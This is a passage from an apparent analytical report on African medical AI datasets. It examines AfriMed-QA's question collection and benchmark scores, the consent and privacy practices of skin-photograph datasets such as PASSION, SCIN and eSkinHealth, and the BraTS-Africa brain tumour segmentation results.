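The review did not catch every bad answer. In a later test, clinicians rated answers to multiple-choice questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They saw some possibility of harm in 39 of 1,430 ratings of human answers (2.7%) and 23 of 1,884 ratings of GPT-4o answers (1.2%). The 2.7% rate is low for human work, but human answers serve as a benchmark's answer key, so when one is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

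### What the crowd supplied

The AfriMed-QA project's website, *The Largest Study on LLMs in African Healthcare*, advertised a plan for 25,000 questions. The table compares that plan with the paper's count.

| Contributors and type of question | Planned | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, multiple-choice | 5,000 | 3,910 |
| Experts, short-answer | – | 359 |
| Crowd, multiple-choice and short-answer | 10,000 | 1,006 |
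| Crowd, consumer questions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All | 25,000 | 15,275 |

The crowd met its target exactly for consumer questions but fell about 90% short for exam questions. Only 129 of its 1,006 exam questions were multiple-choice, so experts wrote 3,910 of the 4,039 multiple-choice questions in the tally. The most likely reason is that exam questions take more effort to write. A consumer question is one sentence written in response to a prompt, while an exam question needs plausible wrong options, a defensible right answer and an explanation that passes review.

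The figure of 129 probably understates the crowd's work, however. The abstract of an earlier version of *AfriMed-QA* counted 3,000 multiple-choice questions with explanations, and experts did not have to write explanations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AfriMed-QA*, an entry in a database of benchmarks, lists 6,910 multiple-choice questions, which is exactly 3,000 more than the experts' 3,910. So trainees and clinicians in the crowd may have written about 3,000 questions that the paper's final tally mostly leaves out. Either way, the main accuracy results are based on the experts' questions. Finding professors through their medical schools and paying them is closer to commissioning questions than to an open call.

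The crowd also seems to have left most consumer questions unanswered. Clinicians were supposed to answer all 10,000, but the finished dataset has only 5,444 human answers in total, and it includes 5,275 exam questions. If all the exam questions have answers, fewer than 200 consumer questions do. The unanswered questions can still be used to prompt a model, but someone has to judge each reply.

Contributions were also spread unevenly across the 16 countries. Nigeria supplied 7,577 questions, half the total. Three of the countries (the Philippines, the United States and Australia) are outside Africa, and the Philippines supplied more questions (320) than Uganda (175). Recruiters gave priority to populous sub-Saharan countries, but Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the region's most populous countries after Nigeria, supplied none. Working only in English must have contributed to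 that.

The expert questions lean even more towards West Africa. Olatunji and colleagues put the region's share at over 60%, but their country table lists 1,495 questions from Ghana and 1,452 from Nigeria out of 3,910, which is 75%. Google's account of the project, *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025), attributes over half to Nigeria alone, compared with 37% in the table. South Africa contributed 54 questions, all on paediatrics.

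### Thirty models in 2024, and later scores

Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 models. Accuracy on the expert multiple-choice questions ranged from 17% for Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, to 79% for GPT-4o. Most of the dataset's questions seem to have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%, and Gemma probably gave answers in a form the scoring software could not read. General models beat specialised medical models of similar size, which matters for clinics with poor internet connections that might prefer to run a small medical model on their own computers.

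These results are old, and newer ones are hard to compare with them. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) gives AfriMed-QA scores for ten models, between 67.2% and 85.7%. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for newer models, shown here beside two from 2024.

| Model | US exam questions (MedQA) | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
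| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | 3,910 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | 3,910 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3% | 88% | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 76% | 25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 85.3% | 72% | 25 |

The last column makes most of the comparison unreliable. Google's AfriMed-QA test set has 25 questions, according to its *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), so each answer is worth four percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro got three fewer questions right than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash, and its score of 76% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The table can't show whether the gap between scores on American and African questions has closed.

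Google also trained MedGemma, its open medical model, on 1,003 AfriMed-QA questions and 182,806 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In Georgia Tech's *New Dataset Makes Health Chatbots Like Google's MedGemma More Mindful* (2025), Google's Mercy Asiedu credits AfriMed-QA with improving the model's performance in African contexts. A test of 25 questions is far too small to confirm that. Training on a public benchmark also makes it a less reliable test, because later models may already have been trained on its questions.

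*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from 245 AfriMed-QA questions and 250 MedQA questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still picked a wrong option at similar rates on both sets, for 53% to 82% of the African questions and 55% to 81% of the American ones. A stronger instruction to hold back cut the average from about 70% to 48% on both sets.

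### Missing knowledge or harder questions?

GPT-4o scored 8.86 points lower on the African expert questions than on the American ones. The obvious explanation is that it knew less about African medicine. Tobi Olatunji, Intron's chief executive and a doctor trained in Nigeria, makes this argument in the Georgia Tech article. When his team described signs of sickle-cell disease, models ranked it too low among the possible causes, apparently because it is less common in the United States. He adds that models may recommend treatments costing over $100,000 to people without insurance. Rutunda and colleagues also think differences in disease, symptoms and health services probably explain part of the gap.

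Ratings by the public lend this some support. Non-clinicians scored the models' replies to consumer questions from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.3 for relevance but only 1.9 for reflecting the local African context, and no other model scored higher on local context. The low scores may be partly harmless, since advice on what to eat with an ulcer need not mention Africa.

Several results in the same paper don't fit the explanation. Eight of the 29 models with both scores did better on the African questions than on the American ones, and the median model scored only 1.6 points lower. GPT-4o got 87% of the Kenyan questions right, almost its American score, but 73% of the Nigerian ones. If it simply lacked African knowledge, it should have struggled with the Kenyan questions too. Its Kenyan score also agrees with the Nairobi finding that it mostly followed local guidelines. (One model's score of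 26% on Nigerian questions is incompatible with its overall 76% and is probably a misprint.)

Olatunji and colleagues suggest that specialties explain the differences between countries, because models did worse in paediatrics, pathology, and obstetrics and gynaecology. This explanation fits South Africa, whose questions were all on paediatrics, and partly fits Nigeria, which supplied most of the pathology questions. It fits poorly for obstetrics and gynaecology, which made up 36% of the Kenyan questions but only 21% of the Nigerian ones.

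Models did better on questions that named an African place, such as one about a patient who had recently travelled to Uganda, than on questions that named none. Trainees wrote most of the questions that named a place, so these may have been easier to begin with. The place name may also have worked as a hint, since medical textbooks link travel to Uganda with malaria. In either case, a question can mention Africa without testing anything that a doctor elsewhere would not know.

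Clinicians' ratings give a more direct test, because raters scored how much each multiple-choice question needed local African expertise. On questions rated as needing it, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.72 on all the questions. Human answers averaged 4.59 on those questions and 4.63 on all of them. But any score above the minimum counted as needing local expertise, so many of these questions may have needed very little.

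Features of the two exams could also produce a gap without any difference in medical knowledge. MedQA questions have four options, while 2,718 of 3,000 AfriMed-QA questions counted had five, so a guess is less likely to be right. This would lower a strong model's score only slightly. If GPT-4o knew the answers to 84% of the American questions and guessed the rest, it would score 88% with four options and just over 87% with five. Wrong answer keys could lower its score more. MedQA had also been public for years, so models may have seen its questions in training, whereas the AfriMed-QA questions were new.

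The 8.86-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how much African knowledge the models lack. The Kenyan scores and the place-name result suggest that much of the gap comes from how hard the questions were and who wrote them, though the sickle-cell example shows that missing knowledge may also contribute. Doctors' scores on both exams would help to separate these causes, because African doctors should also do worse on questions that are simply harder. Developers could also separately score questions whose correct answer depends on the country, such as when a child should receive a vaccine.

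### Consent without patients

All AfriMed-QA contributors signed informed consent forms, data use agreements and privacy agreements. They did not provide any patient records. The exam questions describe invented patients, and contributors wrote the consumer questions in response to invented prompts. Asiedu says the team used prompts partly so that people would not reveal their own health information. Intron Health's *AfriSwitchCare*, a later collection of consultations in which speakers mix languages, also uses simulated patients.

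Paying people to write medical questions avoids the hardest consent problem without solving it. Nobody had to ask patients for permission, explain what a future model might do with their files, or work out how they could withdraw. Crowdsourcing photographs of patients' skin does raise those problems. Undue inducement is also less of a worry with question-writing, because $100 an hour pays a professor for work and does not tempt anyone to reveal their medical history.

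The drawback of written questions is that they don't record what happened to real patients. The correct answer to an exam question is what its author believed, whereas a laboratory result or a patient's recovery can prove a doctor wrong. Exam questions are also tidier than clinic notes. They are written out in full for students, so they would not have exposed GPT-4o's misreading of an abbreviation at Penda.

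Two smaller consent problems remain. According to the project's website, contributors drew on exam-preparation material that African medical schools use, and a form signed by the person who typed in a question does not cover the rights of whoever first wrote it. The second problem is that a voice is personal data even when the words are not. AfriSpeech speakers accepted the platform's terms of use and privacy policy, and the team removed their names. But the public dataset lists each speaker's country, accent, sex and age group. Lesotho and Malawi have only one speaker each, whom an acquaintance could recognise fairly easily.

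### Languages and licences

Medical records in much of Africa are in English, which is not the language of most patients. Intron's later dataset, *AfriHealth-QA Multimodal Multilingual*, includes some entries in other languages. Community health workers in three regions of Nigeria described situations they might face, and doctors answered. The dataset has 7,289 questions, 793 of them with images, from 107 contributors. English still accounts for 7,246 of the 9,303 entries, followed by Yoruba with 964, Hausa with 653, Pidgin with 412 and Igbo with 28. The dataset also includes a measure of how closely each scenario resembles the prompt that inspired it, which helps to identify contributors who only reworded the prompt.

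Other groups are collecting more data in African languages. Zindi (2026), a platform for data-science competitions, offered $5,000 in a contest to build models that answer questions on maternal, sexual and reproductive health. The contest's training data contain about 29,800 questions and answers in Akan, Amharic, Luganda, Swahili and English. Unlike Intron, which pays the people who write the data, Zindi awards its prize to the people who build the models.

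AfriSpeech-200, AfriMed-QA and AfriHealth-QA all carry a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. A university in Accra can use AfriMed-QA for free, but a start-up there that wants to train a paid product on it has to request a commercial licence. The project offers this licence on its website but doesn't state a price there.

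The licence keeps large companies from selling the contributors' work without permission, but it does not give contributors any of the income. The papers on AfriSpeech-200 and AfriMed-QA describe hourly pay and no share of later income. AfriSpeech speakers were paid once for their time, and the public release contained only about 7% of the collection, which implies nearly 2,900 hours in total.

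## Photographing skin disease with patients' consent

To learn to recognise a skin disease such as scabies, a model needs photographs of real patients, each with a reliable diagnosis. Skin is the easiest part of the body to collect images of, because it takes only a phone, not a scanner. Diagnoses are harder to get, since many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people. *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024) describes how doctors in four African countries and researchers in Switzerland collected 4,901 photographs of 1,653 patients between 2020 and 2023.

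### How PASSION collected its photographs

Local dermatologists took the pictures with the kinds of mobile phone people commonly use in each area, usually from several angles. They examined the patients in person and followed them up, which let them see how the illness developed. They labelled the pictures with their diagnoses and recorded each patient's age, sex and affected body part.

Patients gave informed consent under the rules of their own country. Staff then removed identifying features by hand, cropping the picture or painting over part of it. An algorithm searched for irrelevant pictures, near-duplicates and doubtful diagnostic labels. Two people reviewed the irrelevant pictures and near-duplicates, and two dermatologists with experience in sub-Saharan Africa reviewed the doubtful labels. None of these reviewers had helped to collect the data, and a correction required both reviewers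 in a pair to agree.

| Country | Collection area | Patients | Photographs | Photographs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | Nationwide | 985 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| Guinea | Conakry | 384 | 480 | 1.3 |
| Malawi | Lilongwe | 261 | 2,150 | 8.2 |
| Tanzania | Moshi | 23 | 86 | 3.7 |

Madagascar supplied 60% of the patients. Malawi supplied only 16% of the patients but 44% of the photographs, and an eighth photograph of the same rash improves a model less than a photograph of a new patient. Gottfrois and colleagues don't explain Tanzania's low number, which is surprising because the partner there, in Moshi, is a regional training centre for dermatologists. Medicom's *A PASSION to provide dermatological care in LMICs* reported plans to extend the project to Mali and Mauritania, but neither country is in the dataset.

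The diseases also varied by country. The team sorted 44 conditions into eczema, fungal infections, scabies and "others". Fungal infections made up 60% of the Guinean cases, while scabies was the largest group in Madagascar. Malawi and Tanzania together accounted for 121 of the 189 "others".

The patients' skin was somewhat lighter than the project's description suggests. Gottfrois and colleagues describe the dataset as covering types IV to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). But 303 of the 986 photographs in their test set show type III skin, and only 88 show type VI.

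### More sites or more photographs?

To test whether the photographs could help train a model, the team further trained a standard image-recognition network on 80% of the dataset to sort photographs into the four disease categories, and kept the other patients for testing. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares the model gets right in each category, so always naming the most common disease does not raise the score.

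The score fell to 0.64 when the team took a majority vote across each patient's photographs, which is closer to what a clinic would do. Patients with more photographs count for more in the higher score, which may explain part of the drop. The model was also used to detect impetigo, a bacterial infection that steroid creams for eczema can make worse. It flagged 79% of the photographs with impetigo, but only 52% of its warnings were right.

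The most useful experiment tested the effect of the photographs' variety separately from that of their number. The team treated Malawi and Tanzania as one centre and compared models trained on all three centres with models trained on the same amount of data from two. The models trained on all three scored 0.68, and those trained on two averaged 0.61. Shrinking the training set while keeping every centre lowered the score by about 0.02 compared with the full dataset, and leaving out a centre lowered it by another 0.07. A project that can collect only a fixed number of photographs should spread them across the places that will use the tool, even if one hospital could supply them all faster.

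Geography alone probably explains less than the full 0.07. The worst result came from leaving out Malawi and Tanzania, where all the patients were children, and Gottfrois and colleagues suspect that age was the reason. The mix of diseases could also be a reason, because without those two countries the model had few "others" to learn from. The test photographs came from all three centres, so the experiment measured how much worse the model does when its training data leave out a place where clinicians will use it. It didn't measure how well a model trained on photographs from these countries would work in a new one, such as Chad.

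Age had a larger effect than country. A model trained only on patients over 16 scored 0.43, compared with 0.68 for one trained on the same number of samples from all ages. Training only on younger patients lowered the score much less, from 0.70 to 0.66.

More photographs from the same sites also help. *Deep learning for AI-based diagnosis of skin-related neglected tropical diseases* (Yotsu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) trained a similar network on 1,709 photographs of five diseases from Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 84.6% as the share of patients used for training increased from 30% to 70%. With equal numbers of patients, the model did slightly better when laboratory tests had confirmed all the training cases of Buruli ulcer, a destructive bacterial infection, than when some were unconfirmed (80% versus 77%).

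Public collections of skin photographs have grown more in size than in variety. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public datasets into a collection of 1.1 million images for *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*. They estimate that the two darkest skin types, V and VI, appear in 5.8% of the images but account for 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Children appear in 3.0% of the images but make up 31.2% of patients. The 5.8% is approximate because a model had to infer skin type for almost all of the images. The team also found that by 2025 a typical new release added little more variety than a random resample of the existing images would have.

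### Search advertisements in the United States

Google tried to collect images of ordinary rashes faster by asking the people who had them. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting open dataset, the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN). Adults in the United States who searched on a phone for terms such as "hives on skin" might see an advertisement inviting them to contribute. Those who accepted gave consent online, uploaded up to three photographs, and could answer questions about themselves and their symptoms.

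About 657,000 people saw an advertisement, 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749, or roughly one viewer in 114, sent in photographs. Nearly 98% of the submissions showed a real skin condition. After removing spam, duplicates and images that might show children or pornography, the team had 10,408 photographs from 5,033 contributions, collected in about eight months.

SCIN reached people whom hospital datasets usually miss. Among contributors who reported how long their skin problem had lasted, more than half had noticed it within the past week, and growths such as moles and tumours made up less than 5% of the collection. But two-thirds of those who gave their sex were women, and fewer than 1.5% of contributors had skin in the three darkest shades on a ten-shade scale.

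The labels are weaker than PASSION's. Ten American dermatologists labelled the cases from the photographs and the contributors' answers, without meeting anyone, and most submissions had only one reviewer. When a single dermatologist had only the photographs, 59% of cases were diagnosable, compared with 93% when three dermatologists also had a full set of answers. Ward and colleagues warn against treating these labels as clinical diagnoses.

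### Would an open call work in Africa?

SCIN's advertisements could reach only people who search the internet for their symptoms, which would leave out most people in sub-Saharan Africa. The project also excluded children, who have much of Africa's untreated skin disease. PASSION's age experiment suggests that a model trained only on adults would perform badly on children.

Labelling would be the next bottleneck. By a rough count, SCIN needed 6,500 reviews, or about 650 for each of its ten dermatologists. Specialists abroad could do some of this work remotely, but many have little experience with darker skin or with tropical diseases such as yaws.

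Sheriff, the newsletter writer who quoted the 2% figure for African genomic data, tried an open call for photographs in Nigeria. While working at a robotics and AI laboratory in 2020, Sheriff had first written a program to gather Instagram posts tagged with the names of skin conditions. It returned selfies, memes and pictures of cats, and the people who posted them had not agreed to their use in a medical dataset. Sheriff then started Skinbase, which asked people to donate photographs for a team of medics to label. It collected barely 200 images, which Sheriff blames on the lack of an incentive system.

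That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ward and colleagues call SCIN's contributors volunteers and mention no payment, yet SCIN collected 50 times as many photographs as Skinbase. SCIN's main advantage may have been its audience. At its response rate, only about 11,000 views of an advertisement would produce 200 photographs, so Skinbase may have reached too few people. Sheriff also says the project needed a public informed enough to share the right kind of picture. Without figures for how many people heard of Skinbase, nobody can tell whether payment would have saved it.

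### Photographs from rural clinics

The larger African collections of 2025 and 2026 relied on health workers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) released *eSkinHealth*, a dataset of 5,623 photographs from 1,639 cases in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. Nurses and community health workers, trained in photography by dermatologists, took the photographs on tablets in rural clinics. Two dermatologists independently diagnosed each remote case, and a third helped settle disagreements. Dermatologists saw some other patients in person, and laboratory or rapid tests confirmed some cases of Buruli ulcer and yaws.

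This arrangement needs far fewer specialists at the bedside than PASSION did, but it depends on an app that links each picture to the right patient. *An mHealth App (eSkinHealth) for Detecting and Managing Skin Diseases* (Yotsu, 2023) reports a three-month trial of that app at eight health centres in Côte d'Ivoire. Staff at the four centres without the app also had phones or tablets, and the researchers asked them to file photographs under patients' names and numbers. The staff took the photographs but did not file them as asked, so the researchers could not use them to check diagnoses.

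Health workers with the app could enter records offline and upload them later. Text usually uploaded successfully, but photographs often failed to upload in areas with poor connections. The median wait for a remote diagnosis was 21 days. An African version of SCIN would have the same problem, without monthly visits from the research team to help.

The finished dataset covers 47 diseases, but scabies and Buruli ulcer account for about a third of the cases, and many conditions have five or fewer. The best model Wang and colleagues tested on the 24 most common diseases was right 62% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of only 42%. Distinguishing 24 diseases is harder than distinguishing PASSION's four categories, so comparing scores on the two datasets doesn't show which dataset is better.

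Health workers in one southern district of Ethiopia photographed patients during a campaign to hand out scabies medicine. Minyilu, Yimer and Meshesha (2026), in *Harmonized Dual Deep Learning Architectures for Image-Based Diagnostics*, turned those pictures into a dataset of 1,495 images and reached 96.6% accuracy. Their model chose among only three diseases, and always answering "scabies" would have been right 64% of the time. Only 66 images showed podoconiosis, a swelling of the legs caused by irritant soil. As PASSION's experiment with its centres suggests, a model that scores well on photographs from one district may do worse on photographs from another.

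Small teams of health workers can also supply images for testing. In *OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care* (Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues, 2025), 40 participants in five Kenyan counties uploaded 605 photographs, three times as many as Skinbase collected, in five months to check a World Health Organization app.

GATV (2026), a research group in Madrid, describes SkincAIr, a project to build a larger collection. Over three years, the project's dermatologists will photograph and label cases in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Researchers could then train a model on data from four of these countries and test it on the fifth. This would give evidence of how well the model works in a country it wasn't trained on, which PASSION's experiment could not.

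### What patients and parents agreed to

| Dataset | Reported permission | Children | What participants received |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASSION | Informed consent under each country's rules | About two-thirds of patients; who signed is not reported | Not reported |
| eSkinHealth | Use of images; the app trial's form also covered secondary analyses | Included; who signed is not reported | Diagnosis and care; no compensation in the app trial |
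| Ethiopian dataset | Written consent to academic use, including publications | A guardian signed for under-18s | Diagnosis during the medicine campaign; no special compensation |
| SCIN | Online consent to inclusion in an open dataset | Excluded | No payment reported |

None of the papers behind these datasets reports that the consent form named AI training. Patients may well have been told, especially in PASSION, which set out to build AI tools, but readers can't check because the papers don't reproduce the forms. This uncertainty matters most for eSkinHealth, where the photographs were first taken as part of patients' care. According to Yotsu, patients in the app trial consented to "secondary analyses of research data", including the use of lesion images. Staff translated the French form aloud for people who spoke only a local language. Yotsu and colleagues report that all patients in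 their later AI study gave written consent for use of their images.

Publishing a photograph goes further than analysing it, but Wang and colleagues include no consent statement in their paper on the public dataset, writing only that the cases were "approved for study". They also used OpenAI's o1 model to caption every photograph, which meant processing the pictures through a company's service. (In one caption the model mistook the powder of a traditional medicine for pale, scaly skin.) A patient could reasonably accept university research but object to publication or to processing by a company. A tiered form could let patients consent separately to care, research, AI training, processing by outside companies and public release.

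Some consent forms are more precise. *Ambiguities in cutaneous leishmaniasis classification and the need for consensus* describes an Ethiopian study of a parasitic skin disease, done for purposes other than AI. Parents or guardians consented for children, and children aged 12 to 18 also gave their own written agreement, called assent. Patients specifically allowed staff to photograph the lesion and share their data, provided nobody could identify them. The researchers then put the pictures on a protected server where invited clinicians could view them.

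Consent practices also vary outside Africa. *The SLICE-3D dataset* combines skin images from several hospitals for cancer research. Participants in Brisbane agreed to open-access sharing, patients in Barcelona agreed to clinical and scientific use of anonymised images, and a New York hospital used a consent waiver.

The main incentive in the African clinics was diagnosis, not money. Patients in the app trial received no compensation, but the centres with the app recorded 79 cases of neglected tropical skin disease, compared with 17 at the centres without it. For someone with early leprosy, a diagnosis can prevent permanent disability. Because a diagnosis is hard to refuse, asking for photographs is fair only if people who decline receive the same care. Patients also seem to have valued a smaller benefit, seeing their earlier photographs. A community health worker told the researchers that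 patients came back asking to see them and trusted the staff more once they had.

### Recognition and withdrawal

The face is the most obvious way to recognise someone in a skin photograph, and at least 151 PASSION cases involve it. Cropping to the rash helps, but removes surrounding skin that a doctor might use for diagnosis. Another 96 cases involve the pelvic area, and most patients in the dataset are children, so a leak could do harm even if nobody recognised the patient.

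The information attached to a picture can also identify someone. Phones often store the time and sometimes the place of a photograph in the image file. Google's team deleted this data from SCIN. In their published reply to reviewers, Gottfrois and colleagues noted that 72.6% of PASSION's images contained such data, but didn't say whether they would remove the time and place before release. Google's team also hid or merged personal details in SCIN whenever fewer than ten people shared the same combination. The PASSION paper mentions no similar step, although a neighbour might recognise one of only 23 Tanzanian patients from their age, sex, diagnosis and body part.

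Google at least warned SCIN's contributors that someone might identify them from the pictures, and advised them not to post the same images on social media. The team also ran a reverse image search and dropped photographs that already had near-identical copies online. SCIN's licence forbids users to try to identify anyone, but it can't stop them from trying.

To get PASSION's pictures, applicants must fill in a form, describe their project and wait for a committee's approval. The main conditions listed in *PASSION dataset* (2024) are no commercial use, no attempt to identify patients and no sharing of the download link. As with AfriMed-QA, the ban on commercial use also restricts local start-ups. The researchers plan a free tool that patients could use on their phones. In the University of Basel's *AI-supported dermatology* (2024), Gottfrois says the team was testing it in Madagascar and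 would offer it once its accuracy passed 80%.

The committee also makes withdrawal partly possible. The PASSION team knows who has downloaded the dataset, so it can tell those users when a patient withdraws consent and asks for a picture's removal, but it relies on them to delete their copies and retrain their models. Ward and colleagues describe no way to withdraw from SCIN after release. Google could take a photograph off the public site but could not recall copies, and researchers are still using the collection. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (September 2026) used it to compare AI models with doctors.

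Children have the most to gain from a right to withdraw, because someone else consented for them. A child photographed for PASSION at age three in 2021 will turn 18 in 2036. To withdraw then, they would have to know the photograph exists, and the project would need a way to find it without the patient's name. Gottfrois and colleagues plan to pass on withdrawals but don't describe how they would match a patient to an anonymised photograph, or whether anyone will contact the children when they grow up.

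## Pooling hospital brain scans through competitions

Hospitals often hold brain scans long after the patients have left, so they can't ask for consent in person, as someone photographing a rash can. Through a contest called BraTS-Africa, Nigerian imaging centres have released some of their stored scans to developers worldwide. Such scans were rare. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Singh, 2026) cites a review of 110 public MRI datasets that found none from a low- or middle-income country.

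### How BraTS-Africa works

BraTS, the Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge, is a yearly contest that began in 2012. Segmentation means outlining a structure in an image, here mainly glioma, the most common type of tumour that starts in the brain. Doctors use the outline to measure the tumour and plan treatment. Adewole, Rudie and colleagues announced an African edition in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* (2023) because they doubted that existing methods would work in sub-Saharan Africa. Scanners there often produce less detailed images, and patients tend to arrive with more advanced disease.

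The scans came from routine care. The 2023 plan's authors include staff of nine Nigerian hospitals and imaging centres, in cities including Lagos, Kano and Abuja, but the plan doesn't say which of the nine supplied scans. *BraTS-Africa Advances Inclusive Medical AI* (2026), by DQBM, a University of Zurich department that helped to organise the contest, counts seven centres, all in Nigeria. *Advancing Precision* (Bonato, Nanni and Bertoldo, 2025) reports that the 2024 edition added Tanzania and Ghana. This conflicts with DQBM's count, which also covers 2024. Until the organisers clear this up, it is safest to treat results on these scans as evidence about Nigeria.

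The collection is small. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, lists 60 African cases for 2023, compared with 1,470 in that year's main contest for adult glioma. *Brain tumor segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa patient population* (Adewole, Rudie and colleagues, 2026) counts 115 patients across the 2023 and 2024 editions. *Brain Tumor Segmentation in the Sub-Saharan African Population Using Segmentation-Aware Data Augmentation* (Ankomah, Ayivor and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams received 60 cases for training and 35 for validation in 2025. If the organisers reused those 115 patients, the other 20 were hidden test cases. The public dataset has 146 cases, 95 with gliomas and 51 with other tumours.

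Each case consists of four MRI images of the same brain, made with different settings. One, called FLAIR, shows the swelling around a tumour especially well. To anonymise the scans, the organisers converted the files to a research format, which strips out the personal details a scanner stores with an image. They then used software to remove the skull and face, leaving only the brain.

Software drafted outlines of three parts of each tumour to serve as labels. Volunteer radiology specialists corrected the drafts, and senior radiologists approved each result or sent it back. Starting from drafts saves specialists' time, but the software had been trained on earlier BraTS scans from other parts of the world. If the reviewers left small errors in the drafts uncorrected, similar software could score well partly by repeating them.

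Teams receive the training scans with their outlines, build a program, and try it on validation scans whose outlines the organisers withhold. They submit the program, and the organisers run it on test scans that no team has seen. Teams may train on scans from elsewhere but must also report results without them. The top teams win money. In 2023 the organisers also planned prizes, subject to funding, for the best African teams that had completed a training workshop. Nine teams qualified for the ranking in 2023 and six in 2024.

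The main measure is the Dice score, which shows how well the program's outline overlaps the radiologists':

Dice = 2 × volume inside both outlines ÷ (volume inside the program's outline + volume inside the radiologists' outline)

A Dice score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. If the program's outline and the reference outline each enclose 100 cubic centimetres and share 86, the score is 0.86. The program has missed 14 cubic centimetres of tumour and marked 14 that lie outside it. An average Dice score can hide serious failures, because good outlines in most patients and complete misses in a few can produce the same average as slightly loose outlines in every patient.

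### Models trained on scans from elsewhere

According to the 2026 review, models trained mostly on North American and European data lose 3–5% of their Dice score on African scans. In *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* (October 2026), Kaşkaya and Şen found that the loss can be much larger. They tuned two systems on scans from the 2020 BraTS contest. In one, a detector draws a box around the tumour and a second program outlines the tumour inside the box. The other outlines the tumour in a single step. The scores below are for the whole tumour.

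| Patients tested | Two-step system | Two-step system given the correct box | One-step system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 from BraTS 2020, not used in training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 39 from a Spanish hospital | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 95 from BraTS-Africa | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The one-step system lost about 4% of its score between the first group and the African one, in line with the review, but the two-step system lost 12%. Most of that 12% loss disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct box, so its main problem was finding the tumour.

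The drop in scores was also concentrated in a few patients. For the median African patient, using the detector's box instead of the correct one lowered the score by only 0.016 points. But nine of the 95 scored below 0.5 with the two-step system, and the detector found no tumour in three of them. None of the 63 patients in the other groups scored that low. The nine had weaker contrast on their FLAIR images. In four of them, the tumour also seemed to lie low in the brain near the midline, a position that a crude automatic check found in none of the detector's 258 training patients.

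Making the detector less strict cut such failures from nine to four but made its boxes worse overall for the other two groups. A hospital would therefore need local scans to choose the setting. Kaşkaya and Şen chose their setting using the same patients they tested it on, so the improvement in new patients would probably be smaller.

Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, found that foundation models did not consistently perform worse on African scans. Foundation models are large models that developers train on varied data and then adapt to particular tasks. Without any further training, one called MedSAM2 scored 0.86 on BraTS-Africa and 0.82 on Dutch scans. However, the researchers gave it a box taken from the radiologists' own outline, whereas Kaşkaya and Şen's system had to draw the box itself and failed at that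 step. The two studies are therefore compatible, because software can outline a tumour in an African scan well once it has the location, and still fail to find the tumour unaided. Results also depend on the model, even with a correct box. Medical-SAM2, given the same help, scored only 0.57 on the African FLAIR images, compared with 0.70 on the Dutch ones.

Mouheb and colleagues also trained three models to outline tumours without a box. Two were foundation models, BrainIAC and 3DINO, and the third was a U-Net, a standard network trained from scratch.

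| Model | BraTS-Africa, 73 training cases | Dutch scans, 75 training cases | Dutch scans, 700 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| BrainIAC | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3DINO | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The African and Dutch scores are fairly close when the numbers of cases are similar, while extra Dutch cases raise the scores of the U-Net and BrainIAC by about 0.2. Mouheb and colleagues conclude that dataset size matters more than origin. This suggests that hospitals would close much of the gap by sharing more scans.

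### What the African cases added

The size of that effect depends on the training method. Ankomah and colleagues, who won the 2025 contest, trained only on the 60 African cases. Their best combination of models averaged 0.867 across the three scored tumour regions on the validation scans. Even an improved U-Net scored 0.88 for the whole tumour after brief training. The U-Net in the Dutch comparison scored only 0.55 with slightly more African cases. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Mouheb and colleagues included tumours other than gliomas and used only the FLAIR images. But the gap is so wide that poor training probably explains much of the low score, and a better method would have depended less on extra cases.

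Ankomah and colleagues also enlarged their dataset with five altered copies of each training case, made partly by stretching the tumours into new shapes. After long training, their best single model scored 0.850 with the copies and 0.865 without them, so in this case the copies could not replace scans from new patients. *EMedNeXt* (2025) dealt with the shortage by adding scans from the contest's main glioma collection.

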